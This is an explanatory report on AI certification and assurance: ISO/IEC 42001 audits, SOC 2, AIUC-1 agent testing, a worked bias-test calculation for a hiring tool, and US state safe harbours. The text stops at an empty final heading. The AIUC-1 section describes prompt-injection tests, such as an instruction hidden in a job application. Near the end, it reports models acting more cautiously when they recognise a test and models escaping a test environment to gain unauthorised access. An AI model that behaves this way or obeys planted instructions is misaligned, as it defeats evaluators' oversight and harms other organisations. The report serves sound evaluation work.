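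According to iTeh Standards' *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), each auditor needs education equivalent to university level, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least a year of work related to AI systems. Each also needs 24 hours of audit training and recent experience auditing management systems. The audit team as a whole must know every control in Annex A and be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

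A year of AI-related work is not much experience for somebody who has to judge whether a bias test makes sense. The certifier can make up for this by combining specialists, because it has to match the team to the client's technology and sector. A team for the ranking tool would need somebody who knows hiring. Until the end of 2027, a transitional rule lets team leaders count audits of information security systems in place of the ISO/IEC 42001 audits they would otherwise need to have taken part in. A buyer who receives a certificate today may therefore be relying on a team leader whose qualifying audit experience is in information security.

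ISO/IEC 42006 also has a binding annex on audit time, with worked examples in a second annex. Audit time limits how many records, such as release files, auditors can sample, and competing certifiers have a reason to offer short, cheap audits. The rules bar a certifier from using a rehearsal audit to justify shortening the real one.

Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client will withhold anything as confidential, including source code and raw data. The certifier then decides whether the auditors can do the job properly without that material. If they can't, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access. Because the certifier may decide that they can, a buyer can't assume that the auditors saw the code.

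The standard also changes the certificate, which must identify the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used and state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A company therefore may not use the certificate to justify putting a mark on the ranking tool.

### From accreditation body to certifier to company

Anyone can issue a certificate, so accreditation is meant to give buyers a reason to trust the certifier. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits certifiers. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists the requirements the board assesses them against, including ISO/IEC 42006 and one of the board's own accreditation rules, in addition to the general requirements in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

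India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses a checklist for part of this work in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The certifier lists its own documents on the form and fills in one column of the checklist, and the board's assessors complete the rest. The additions from ISO/IEC 42006 appear in red.

The supply of certifiers is still growing. O'Bannon (2026), in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, reported in July that Aprio, a US accounting and advisory firm, had been accredited to certify organizations to ISO/IEC 42001. If Aprio now certifies the software company, the accreditation body vouches only for Aprio. The accreditation body has not examined the ranking tool, and Aprio has very likely done no more than read some of the tool's files. Aprio is also not allowed to advise the company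 on managing AI risk while certifying it.

Companies often confuse certification with accreditation. IQ-EQ (2025), an investor services group, announced that it was among the first in its sector "to achieve this accreditation", though it had received a certificate. Even BSI's page on ISO/IEC 42006 describes certifiers as providing "accreditation". The mistake is usually harmless, but a buyer who looks for IQ-EQ in a list of accredited certifiers won't find it.

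### Reading a certificate

Suppose the software company also sells a shift-planning program, and every page of its website says "We are ISO 42001 certified", including the page for the ranking tool. The shop chain asks for the certificate.

| Item on the certificate | Entry | What the chain can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation and site | The company's Leeds office | The Dublin team that builds the ranking tool is outside the certificate |
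| Scope | Development and support of shift-planning software | The ranking tool is outside it too |
| Statement of applicability | Version 3 | This is the version to ask for, even if the company now uses version 5 |
| Dates | 20 May 2026 to 19 May 2029 | The first surveillance audit is due by May 2027 |
| Certifier and accreditation body | A name and mark for each | The chain can check both |
| Labelling | No authority to label products, processes or services | A badge on the ranking tool would be improper |

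The sentence on the website is true of the company but misleading on the ranking tool's page. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to prohibit their clients from implying that a certificate covers activities or sites outside its scope, so the chain could complain to the certifier as well as to the company.

Real scopes can be just as narrow. AWS's certificate of November 2024 covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. The announcement named them, so a customer using a different Amazon AI service could see that it wasn't covered. Integral Ad Science also named its two added products, but it claimed that the certification demonstrates that its use of AI is "safe, responsible and transparent". ISO/IEC 42001 sets no standard of safety that an auditor could have used to test whether that use was safe.

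A buyer should start with the certificate, because a certification logo doesn't show what the certificate covers. Accreditation bodies run a database of certificates, IAF CertSearch (2025), and certifiers confirm a certificate's status and scope on request. If the scope includes the product, the buyer should next ask for the matching statement of applicability, with the reasons for each exclusion. The buyer should then ask for the product's impact assessment, the test criteria with their dates, the latest test results for the version on sale, and any nonconformities from the last audit with the company's response.

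The company can refuse most of this, because the standard requires it to share its controls with interested parties only "as appropriate". A large customer can make disclosure a condition of the contract. A small one may have to settle for the certificate, but it should still do its own checks. In the press release *Among the Giants* (2026), however, the Malaysian technology provider Aventra Group promises that its certificate lets clients "entirely bypass" vendor reviews that take months. Some of those reviews repeat questions about policies and training that a certifier has already covered, and clients can reasonably skip those questions. But the certifier has not asked whether the product suits the client's own data and customers.

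### How many certificates are there?

ISO's yearly survey is the best source for the number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but it has only just begun to count them. The 2024 edition has no line for ISO/IEC 42001, although Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001. The next edition includes ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time, according to *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) from Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies. Its headline figures are for older standards. As of 31 December 2025, there were more than 3.28 million certificates across the survey, about half of them (1,611,729) for the quality standard ISO 9001. The survey leaves out certificates from certifiers without recognised accreditation.

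Aventra says in a press release that fewer than 400 organisations worldwide hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It gives no source, and it benefits from a low number because it advertises its place in an "elite tier". The true figure for late 2026 could be much higher, but it would have to be more than a hundred times higher for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates to be nearly as common as ISO/IEC 27001 certificates.

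Several large AI developers hold the certificate, though lists of holders vary in quality. The AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* names Anthropic, IBM Granite, the automation company UiPath and Singapore's Changi Airport. AI CERTs, a training vendor, adds Google Cloud and Microsoft. The handbook describes Anthropic's certificate of January 2025 as the first, but AWS had announced its own two months earlier. "IBM Granite" is also an odd entry, because Granite is a family of language models and the standard applies to the organisation that manages them.

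### Why certify the process at all?

Certifiers reply that process is what they can check. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* promotes the certificate as independent verification that an organisation has "established effective processes to govern AI responsibly". Bureau Veritas sells such certificates, but the case for auditing process doesn't depend on who makes it. No single accuracy test covers a triage tool, a fraud detector and a chatbot, but for each of them an auditor at any company can examine who approves releases, the record of past failures and the way to stop the system.

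This is a good argument for auditing management, and it explains why the standard has no pass marks for products, but it is a weaker reason to rely on the certificate alone. The argument depends on management being "effective", and auditors mostly see whether a company follows its procedures and corrects its mistakes. Research is needed to show whether companies that do so also build better AI systems. For now, the closest evidence comes from studies of older ISO management standards.

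The standards bodies treat product certification as separate. According to ISO (2025), ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of a wider scheme for AI products under another standard, ISO/IEC 17065. Such a scheme could accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence about management, to avoid duplicate work, but it would need its own criteria for the product.

With the ranking tool, for example, an auditor would find nothing wrong with how the company handled its ratio of 0.67 at the stricter cut-off. The certificate would look the same if the ratio had been 0.4 and the company had handled it the same way, so a shop chain deciding how many applicants to interview needs the ratio itself.

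## What can outsiders learn by testing the AI system itself?

Evidence about an AI system comes from running it or from records of other people running it. Examples include a ranking tool's selection rates and the number of urgent patients a triage tool missed. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast, is evidence about an organisation.

Suppose the shop chain pays an outside tester to examine the ranking tool rather than rely on the software company's figures. How much she learns depends largely on what the company lets her see.

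### Outputs, records and internals

With access only to outputs, the tester can submit applications and read the rankings. She can count how many women and men reach the interview list. She can also submit the same application under a man's name and a woman's name, as testers did with job-matching software in one of Singapore's testing pilots. But she can't see why two applicants rank differently, and she has to trust the company's claim that she is testing the version the shops use.

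| Access | What the tester can find out | What she still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Selection rates, and whether a changed name moves an application | The cause of a difference, and which version the shops use |
| Logs and documentation as well | The version history, the results of earlier tests, and how recruiters used the rankings | Anything that nobody recorded |
| The model's internals as well | Which facts about an applicant raise or lower the score | How the tool will treat applicants unlike any in the data |

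Access to a model's internals is most useful when the model is simple. If the ranking tool adds up points for 20 facts about an applicant, the tester can read the penalty for a gap in employment directly. A large language model has billions of internal values, and researchers can interpret only some of how they produce its output.

AI developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software, according to the Journal of Accountancy. This is understandable, since the code may be a trade secret and the logs contain applicants' personal data. A contract can deal with much of this, for example by requiring the tester to work on the company's premises and take away only totals.

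The tester should also be free to choose her method. If she repeats the company's own test on the company's own data, she mostly checks whether the company calculated its results correctly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for companies that train the most capable models, sees a separate benefit in assessors who use their own methods, because they can show whether a safety conclusion holds up under a different test.

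### A bias test on 600 applicants

The tester takes 600 recent applications to the chain, 400 from men and 200 from women. The tool selects 120 of the men and 48 of the women.

Men: 120 ÷ 400 = 30%

Women: 48 ÷ 200 = 24%

Ratio: 24% ÷ 30% = 0.80

The tool barely meets the four-fifths threshold. If it had selected 47 women instead of 48, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed. Another 600 applications from similar people would almost certainly give a slightly different ratio, so the tester needs to estimate how much the ratio could vary by chance.

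The usual way is to calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For a ratio, the calculation uses natural logarithms. The standard error, which measures the spread due to chance, is:

√(1/48 − 1/200 + 1/120 − 1/400) ≈ 0.147

The logarithm of 0.80 is about −0.223. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −0.512 and 0.065, which convert back to ratios of roughly 0.60 and 1.07. The interval therefore ranges from women reaching the list at three-fifths of the rate for men to women reaching it slightly more often than men.

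Meeting the threshold on this sample therefore shows very little. A tool with a true ratio of 0.70, selecting 30% of men and 21% of women in the long run, would pass a test of this size about one time in five, and a tool with a true ratio of 0.90 would fail about as often.

The company could also correctly report that the test found no statistically significant difference between women and men, because the interval includes 1. But the interval includes 1 partly because the sample is small. The fewer applications a company tests, the easier it is to find no significant difference, so a buyer should never accept that finding without the number of applications tested.

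With ten times as many applications and the same rates, the interval would shrink to about 0.73 to 0.88, which still includes ratios on both sides of the 0.80 threshold. The same calculation gives an interval of about 0.77 to 1.00 for the software company's corrected version, which scored 0.875 on 2,000 applications. Releasing that version was still reasonable, but the company hadn't shown that the true ratio was above 0.80.

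A stricter criterion would require the whole interval to lie above 0.80. A tool that selected 30% of men and 27% of women would then need about 1,400 applicants in each group to pass. A large chain could reach that number for women and men, but probably not for every ethnic group in every region. A more practical rule would require the company to report the four counts along with the ratio, so that anyone can work out the interval, and to repeat the calculation as real applications accumulate.

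### SOC 2 reports

A software company asked for independent evidence may offer a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's opinion on its controls, instead of a test result. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), a professional body for accountants, writes the criteria. They cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Every report covers security, and the company chooses which of the other four to include.

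There are two types of report. Suppose the company has a rule that a second engineer must approve every change to the ranking software. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the accountant judges whether the rule is suitably designed and in place on that date. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the accountant also samples the changes made in those six months and checks whether a second engineer approved them. A company that introduced the rule on 29 June could get a clean Type 1 report, but it would have no record of approvals for most of the period covered by the Type 2 report.

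A Type 2 report is therefore much better evidence that people follow the rule. It also lists the accountant's tests and any exceptions. A buyer should read that list, because an accountant can give a favourable overall opinion despite a few missed approvals. The report covers nothing after the end of its reporting period. Until the next report, companies often issue a letter saying that nothing important has changed, but that letter is the company's own claim.

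Neither type would show the shop chain whether the ranking tool is fair. A tool that reads every application correctly and then applies a biased formula could still meet the processing integrity criterion, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. *AI Accuracy*, a page from the accounting firm Sensiba, similarly says that traditional SOC reports do not validate a model's logic or bias. Sensiba sells an alternative called agreed-upon procedures, in which the client and the accountant agree on specific tests and the accountant reports the results without giving an overall opinion. For the ranking tool, one test could be to recalculate the selection rates from the raw counts.

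SOC 2 may soon cover AI in more detail. Umesh reports that the AICPA published draft criteria in October 2026 with new "points of focus" on topics such as model monitoring, data poisoning, training data and automated decision-making. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the changes, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt them earlier. Points of focus help an accountant apply a criterion and are not separate requirements. An accountant using the point on model monitoring would ask whether the company watches for changes in the tool's behaviour, but the company could satisfy the accountant without meeting any particular selection ratio.

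### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

The AIUC-1 certification does include tests of the system. It covers AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions, such as sending an email or issuing a refund. The ranking tool would become an agent if it also wrote to applicants and booked their interviews. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, created the standard. The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Fortune (2025).

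The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. According to Sensiba, an accredited auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent then has to withstand thousands of adversarial prompts. One such prompt might hide an instruction in a job application telling the agent to put that applicant first. Sensiba is provisionally accredited to carry out the audits, so it has an interest in praising them, but an auditor who can review code and logs has more access than most outside testers.

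Some of the technical requirements are quite specific. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* reproduces requirement D002, under which outside experts must test at least every three months for false content that the agent presents as fact. The expected evidence is a report covering the risks tested, the method, the findings and a timetable for repairs. Another requirement calls for equally frequent testing of tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other software. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says testers check whether the agent carries out unauthorised actions, reaches restricted information or makes decisions outside its scope.

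AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while the audit firm Schellman collects evidence and writes a detailed report. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a similar role for BSI, which audits the operational controls. AIUC retests the agent each quarter between annual audits. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, so a buyer should also ask for the latest quarterly results.

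The accounting firm KPMG obtained AIUC-1 certification for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff by voice and summarises their expertise. CFO Dive reports that testers ran more than 900 tests on the agent, including attempts to make it invent facts or obey hidden instructions, and found no critical or major vulnerabilities. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal, said the certification is evidence of rigour but doesn't eliminate risk.

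Adversarial tests are better at finding weaknesses than at estimating how often ordinary users will meet one, because they concentrate on attacks that somebody has thought of. If testers had instead drawn 900 conversations at random from everyday use, and none had gone badly wrong, they could be 95% confident that the true rate of bad failures was below about 1 in 300. That would still allow up to about 100 bad failures in 30,000 interviews.

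AIUC-1 has a familiar problem with scope. As Zeltser points out, it does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to certify and with which tools and data. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, model versions and data flows the audit covered. Documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society. If the ranking company certified an interview-booking agent, the shop chain would therefore have to ask whether anybody had tested the selection rates.

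A more unusual problem is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, whose customers were the companies they rated, and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that leniency would lose them money, because their insurance business would bear the losses on certified agents. That is a real incentive, but it works only for harms that lead to insurance claims, and a woman who never learns that software ranked her too low won't make a claim.

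In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC partnered on a certification that offers what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). If the two parts keep their existing arrangements, a licensed accountant will examine the company's controls and AIUC will test the agent's behaviour every quarter. The quarterly tests would update only the evidence about the agent, while the accountant's opinion on the controls would still apply to a fixed date or period.

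Some companies had already combined several kinds of evidence themselves. Fieldguide, which sells software to audit firms, earned an AIUC-1 certificate in May 2026 and already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Customers of such a company have evidence about how it manages AI, whether its controls worked over a period, and how one agent responded to attacks.

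### A trial of third-party assurance

Kim and colleagues designed their method, which combines evidence about an organisation with evidence about its system, to meet five requirements. An assessment should look at both process and outcomes, cover every stage of a system's life and everyone involved, give assessors clear instructions, lead to concrete recommendations, and have evidence that it is usable and effective. Many tools would fail the last requirement, since earlier research found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came without even suggestive evidence of this kind.

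The prototype has four parts. A responsibility matrix shows who should have done what at each stage, and an interview guide provides questions for each role. A "maturity matrix" rates process and outcomes separately on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For example, one row covers whether the team considered how the system would fit into existing work, and the next covers whether it does. The fourth part is a template for the report, which gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest grade is for inadequate access, so assessors don't have to guess when they haven't seen enough.

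Two members of the research team ran the pilots. They interviewed four employees who had worked on the document-tagging tool and seven people involved in the housing tool, for one to two hours each. The six experts came from finance, the car industry and a non-profit, and gave their opinions after a ten-minute presentation.

The interviews uncovered serious problems. The private firm built its tagging tool because the business was eager to show it was doing something with AI, although it had little evidence that the project was technically feasible. The developers had not properly consulted the intended users, who responded badly to the tool during testing, and the firm never deployed it. At the public agency, a staff member who would use the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, so some knowledge about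 early decisions had been lost.

A bias test would have missed most of this, since nobody can tell from a tool's outputs that its users never wanted it. But the pilots also fell short of the design. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance records or documentation, so they never tested the part of the method that would check outcomes directly. Under their own report template, the right grade for the outcomes would arguably have been "inadequate access". The firm had also retired the tagging tool before the assessment began, so the researchers could not see whether the recommendations helped.

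The experts mostly found the method clear and comprehensive, but they disagreed about how often assessors would make mistakes with it. One thought it too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. A lawyer at a car company could not imagine any organisation they had worked for agreeing to third-party assurance. Kim and colleagues conclude that companies currently lack the incentive to agree to it. They suggest that if money is short, assessors should start early, when the company is still deciding whether to build the system. An early assessment would have saved the firm with the tagging tool much work, but a buyer choosing between finished products needs an assessment done after they are built.

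### How a good test can mislead

A tester can run a test correctly and still measure the wrong thing. For a woman applying for a job, the harm that matters is losing an interview that an equally capable man would have got. The selection ratio doesn't measure this, because it doesn't account for applicants' ability. Submitting the same application under a man's name and a woman's name comes closer, but would miss a penalty for employment gaps, because both copies show the same gaps. The two tests together are better evidence than either alone.

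The remedy is to start from the harm and write down how the test relates to it. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The objective is for the agent to use only approved payment tools and stay within its limits. The evidence includes the agent's configuration, its limits and records of its past tool calls. An independent assessor then tries to make the agent break the rules, and the report gives the criteria for passing, the findings, any repairs and retests, and the remaining risk. The bank decides whether it can accept that risk. A buyer who reads such a report can see when a test doesn't address the harm they are worried about, for example when it covers refunds but their concern is leaked account details.

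A valid result can also go out of date when the system or the way people use it changes. AIUC lists many events that should lead to a reassessment, including new instructions to the model, new tools or permissions, a new group of customers and a serious incident. It argues that assessing only the underlying model can't establish whether a company properly controls the system built around it. If a bank adds a payment tool to a chatbot, the risk changes even if the model stays the same.

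Regular retesting helps, but a company that releases weekly could put out a dozen versions between quarterly tests. AIUC therefore recommends retesting after changes as well as on a schedule, and repeating only the affected tests if the company can show that everything else stayed the same. It also suggests that evidence include an expiry date, the exact configuration and the version of the criteria. The ranking tool's report could list the ratio as valid for version 4.2 at a 30% cut-off until 30 June or the next retraining, whichever comes first. The main weakness is that the company usually decides which changes matter. A tester who can see the change log can challenge that decision, which is another reason to ask for access to more than the system's outputs.

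Recent language models sometimes write, while working on a task, that it looks like a test. A ranking tool that adds up points can't do this, but one that runs on a language model might. If such a model behaves more cautiously when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is in use. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, because the reasoning it displays may not reflect the steps it took. AIUC makes this point about displayed reasoning in general, and recommends relying on records of what the system did: its inputs, its tool calls, people's approvals and the consequences.

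Researchers have proposed making tests harder to distinguish from real use. For the ranking tool, the tester could mix altered applications in with genuine ones and compare the results with the logs from the shops. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also try to suppress the activity associated with recognising a test and see whether the model behaves differently.

Realistic tests are more dangerous with agents because they give the agents working tools. CFO Dive reports that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a testing environment and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Testers can reduce this risk by cutting the agent off from the internet and replacing real services with imitations, but each imitation adds another sign of a test that the model could detect.

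## What does a company gain by adopting a framework, and what does a false claim cost?

Testing the ranking tool properly costs money and may produce a ratio that the software company would rather not disclose. Kim and colleagues concluded that companies currently lack the incentive to accept third-party assurance. The incentives that do exist come from customers, governments, insurers, bank examiners and courts. Some of these groups reward good evidence, but others will reward a company for little more than a policy document.

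### Customers, governments and insurers

A customer can refuse to buy without evidence. If the shop chain requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the software company needs one to make the sale. A certificate can also speed up a sale, and Aventra advertises that its clients can skip months of vendor review. But the company will produce whatever evidence the customer asks for. The chain gives it a reason to measure selection rates by asking how many women and men applied and were selected, but not by asking only for a certificate.

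Governments are large customers, so their purchasing conditions can affect a whole market. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems and assess their effects before using them. Agencies need the vendor's help for much of this, which favours vendors that already have test reports. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that governments go further and write audit requirements into their purchases of the most capable AI, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. Their proposal would not affect a company that sells a simple ranking tool.

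Insurers have a financial reason to care whether the evidence is good. Suppose an insurer thinks the software company has a 2% chance each year of a $1 million claim, so the expected loss is $20,000. If the insurer sees good test results and lowers its estimate to 1%, the expected loss falls to $10,000, and the company might save up to $10,000 a year on its premium. An audit that costs $30,000 a year would not pay for itself through that saving, but it might still be worth buying if the insurer would otherwise refuse cover.

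AIUC is the clearest example of this incentive, because it both insures and certifies agents. The rest of the market is less settled. According to Brundage and colleagues, insurers have asked governments to decide whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies. If ordinary policies stop covering AI, companies will need special cover, and insurers can demand evidence before selling it. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that governments require the most advanced AI companies to carry explicit cover for AI risks when they sell to the state. Two of the paper's contributors work for AIUC, which would probably benefit from this requirement.

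### How an examiner's question becomes a bank's policy

On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework to help its examiners review banks' use of AI. The framework has sixteen components grouped under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The assurance pillar concerns evidence that controls keep working, and covers testing, documentation, vendors and internal audit.

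According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC says that its framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and that banks need not use it to assess themselves. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and should adapt their work to a bank's size and the importance of each use of AI.

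Even so, banks have good reason to read the framework. Suppose a bank uses an agent that can waive late fees. An examiner who has read the framework will probably ask what the agent may do and when a person must approve its decisions. If the bank has nothing in writing, the examiner can't accuse it of breaching the framework. But the OCC still expects banks to operate safely and lawfully, and the examiner may doubt that a bank can control an agent whose limits it has never written down. The bank will most likely write down those limits before the next examination, and it may also ask the agent's vendor for test results.

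Other banks can learn what to prepare without waiting for an examiner. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarised the framework for the law firm's clients nine days after it appeared. The summary repeats that the framework creates no requirements, but adds that it provides insight into what examiners may consider. An optional item can therefore come to look expected. For example, the OCC does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI (how much AI risk they will accept), but Morrison Foerster's summary of the governance component says a bank's board and senior management "may establish" one, and a cautious bank will be tempted to do so.

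A bank that has followed the NIST AI RMF already has some of the answers. For example, its record of a system's purpose under Map 1.1 covers much of the OCC's first component. But an examiner may care more about what a system can do than about how complete the bank's file is. The OCC notes that a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

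### The Texas defence

Some US states have written voluntary frameworks into law as a safe harbour, which protects a company from some liability if it followed a named framework. The main example in force is the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149). It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Texas Passes Most Comprehensive AI Governance Bill*.

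The act bans a short list of mostly intentional harms, such as building an AI system to encourage suicide or discriminate unlawfully. Only the state attorney general can sue under it, although state agencies can add sanctions against businesses they license. The attorney general must first give the company notice and 60 days to fix the problem. A violation that the company can't fix carries a penalty of between $80,000 and $200,000.

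A company has a defence if it discovers the violation itself in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including adversarial testing
- following guidelines set by state agencies
- an internal review process, if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised AI risk framework

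The framework therefore matters only for the fourth route. Suppose an engineer at the software company secretly programs the ranking tool to mark down applicants over 50. If the company finds this through testing, it can use the defence without having followed any framework. If an internal review finds it, the company also has to show that it was substantially complying with a framework at the time. It would need to identify the framework and show that the review uncovered the problem. For a ranking tool that adds up points, the NIST AI RMF would be a more natural choice than the generative AI profile, and it would very likely count as a recognised framework.

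The act doesn't define "substantially complies". The profile has more than 200 suggested actions, so a company and the attorney general could easily disagree about whether 120 of them are enough. The act also doesn't specify who has to prove the defence. Courts usually put that burden on the defendant, and would probably do so here. Separately, the act presumes that the company used reasonable care, whether or not it follows a framework, and the attorney general has to rebut that presumption.

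The defence is of limited use because the act covers so little. A ratio of 0.67 between women's and men's selection rates would not violate the Texas ban on discrimination, since unequal results alone don't prove intent under the act. The same ratio could still lead to a claim under federal employment law, where the Texas defence doesn't apply.

Courts have had little time to interpret the act, which has been in force for less than a year, and the 60-day cure period will keep some disputes out of court. The act's future also depends partly on the federal government. In a statement printed with the Texas Legislature's final text, the governor told state agencies to protect federal funding if federal law prohibits states from enforcing AI rules.

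### The Colorado defence that never took effect

Colorado enacted a more demanding defence and then repealed it. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) passed an AI act that required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in hiring. Businesses that used such systems also needed a risk management programme that was reasonable for their size and in light of the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework.

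The act also created an affirmative defence, which applied only to lawsuits by the attorney general. The company had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation through adversarial testing, an internal review or user feedback that it had encouraged, and that it otherwise complied with a framework. The wording on frameworks was stricter than for the risk programme because it listed the NIST AI RMF *and* ISO/IEC 42001, although a company could instead use an equivalent framework or one chosen by the attorney general.

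No court could apply this defence, because the act never took effect. The legislature first moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, as Government Technology reported. The AI company xAI then challenged the act in federal court. On 24 April 2026 the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and three days later a judge suspended enforcement, according to LawFuel. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

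| | Texas HB 149 | Colorado's 2024 act | Colorado's 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Repealed before it took effect | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Framework in the defence | NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework | NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, an equivalent, or one chosen by the attorney general | No framework defence |
| What else the company must show | An internal review found the violation | The company found the violation and cured it | Not applicable |
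| Burden of proof | Not specified | On the company | Not applicable |

The new Colorado law requires notices, explanations and records instead. It drops the duty of care, and violations can cost up to $20,000 each, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The attorney general usually must give a company 60 days to fix a curable violation, but not if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Complying with the new law is not a defence under any other law.

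Good records may still protect a company in Colorado. In a discrimination case under state law, the Colorado General Assembly's new act divides fault between the developer and the business that used the system. The developer is liable only if the business used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised or agreed to. If the software company's contract limits the ranking tool to customers who interview at least the top 30% of applicants, and the shop chain interviews only the top 10%, the contract and the company's test report would be good evidence that the chain was at fault. The act requires developers to keep version identifiers and change logs for three years, so a lawyer should also be able to find out which version the chain used.

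### What a court might count as reasonable care

A framework can matter in court even where no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, the court decides whether a company was as careful as a reasonable company would have been. Published guidance can help show which precautions were known and practical at the time. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will use AI frameworks "to demonstrate reasonable care", even though Colorado no longer offers a framework defence.

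The guidance can also help people who sue a company. A rejected applicant's lawyer could point to NIST's Measure 2.3, which covers testing in realistic conditions, and ask why the careless competitor tested with invented applications for office jobs. The competitor could reply that the framework is voluntary, but it would still have to explain why it skipped such a basic test.

Following common practice doesn't rule out liability either. In 1928 a storm off New Jersey sank two coal barges whose tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could similarly find that every AI company in a sector followed the NIST framework and that all of them should have done more.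 This is especially likely where the framework lets the company decide how much harm is tolerable, because a court doesn't have to accept that decision.

### Does a safe harbour reward paperwork?

In both Texas and Colorado, the framework defence requires a company to have discovered the violation as well as adopted a framework. A company therefore can't gain protection just by buying a template policy and filing it, which is what critics of safe harbours worry about. Colorado also required the company to cure the violation, which Texas leaves to a separate provision.

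NIST lets organisations choose which items in its framework to follow and set their own risk tolerance. If a legislature makes compliance with the framework a legal test, judges must therefore decide which items a careful company could reasonably omit. They may find it easier to check whether a document exists than whether it changed anything.

Supporters of safe harbours reply that small firms need a reason to start managing AI risk. A software company with twelve employees may have no compliance staff, and its owner may see little point in an inventory of AI systems until a lawyer explains that it could help in court. With a named framework, the owner also knows where to begin. This is a good argument, but neither state's law fits it very well. Colorado's first option would have required a small company to comply with two frameworks. The Colorado General Assembly exempted some businesses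 with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme, but a business that used the exemption might have lacked the framework compliance it needed for the defence. In Texas, a small firm may do better to test its product, because the defence for violations found through testing doesn't require a framework.

On balance, the case for a safe harbour is strongest when protection depends on finding and fixing a problem, with dated records to prove it. Colorado's 2024 act came closer to this than the Texas law does. A small company could meet such a condition with a short file recording the test, the result, the repair and the retest, but a long policy without any tests would not be enough.

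The adoption percentages in sales material are an unreliable guide to these incentives. A percentage of companies that "use the NIST AI RMF" is informative only if readers know whom the survey covered, how many of them responded and what counted as "use". NIST doesn't certify anyone, so researchers can't check the answers against a register.

### When the claim is false

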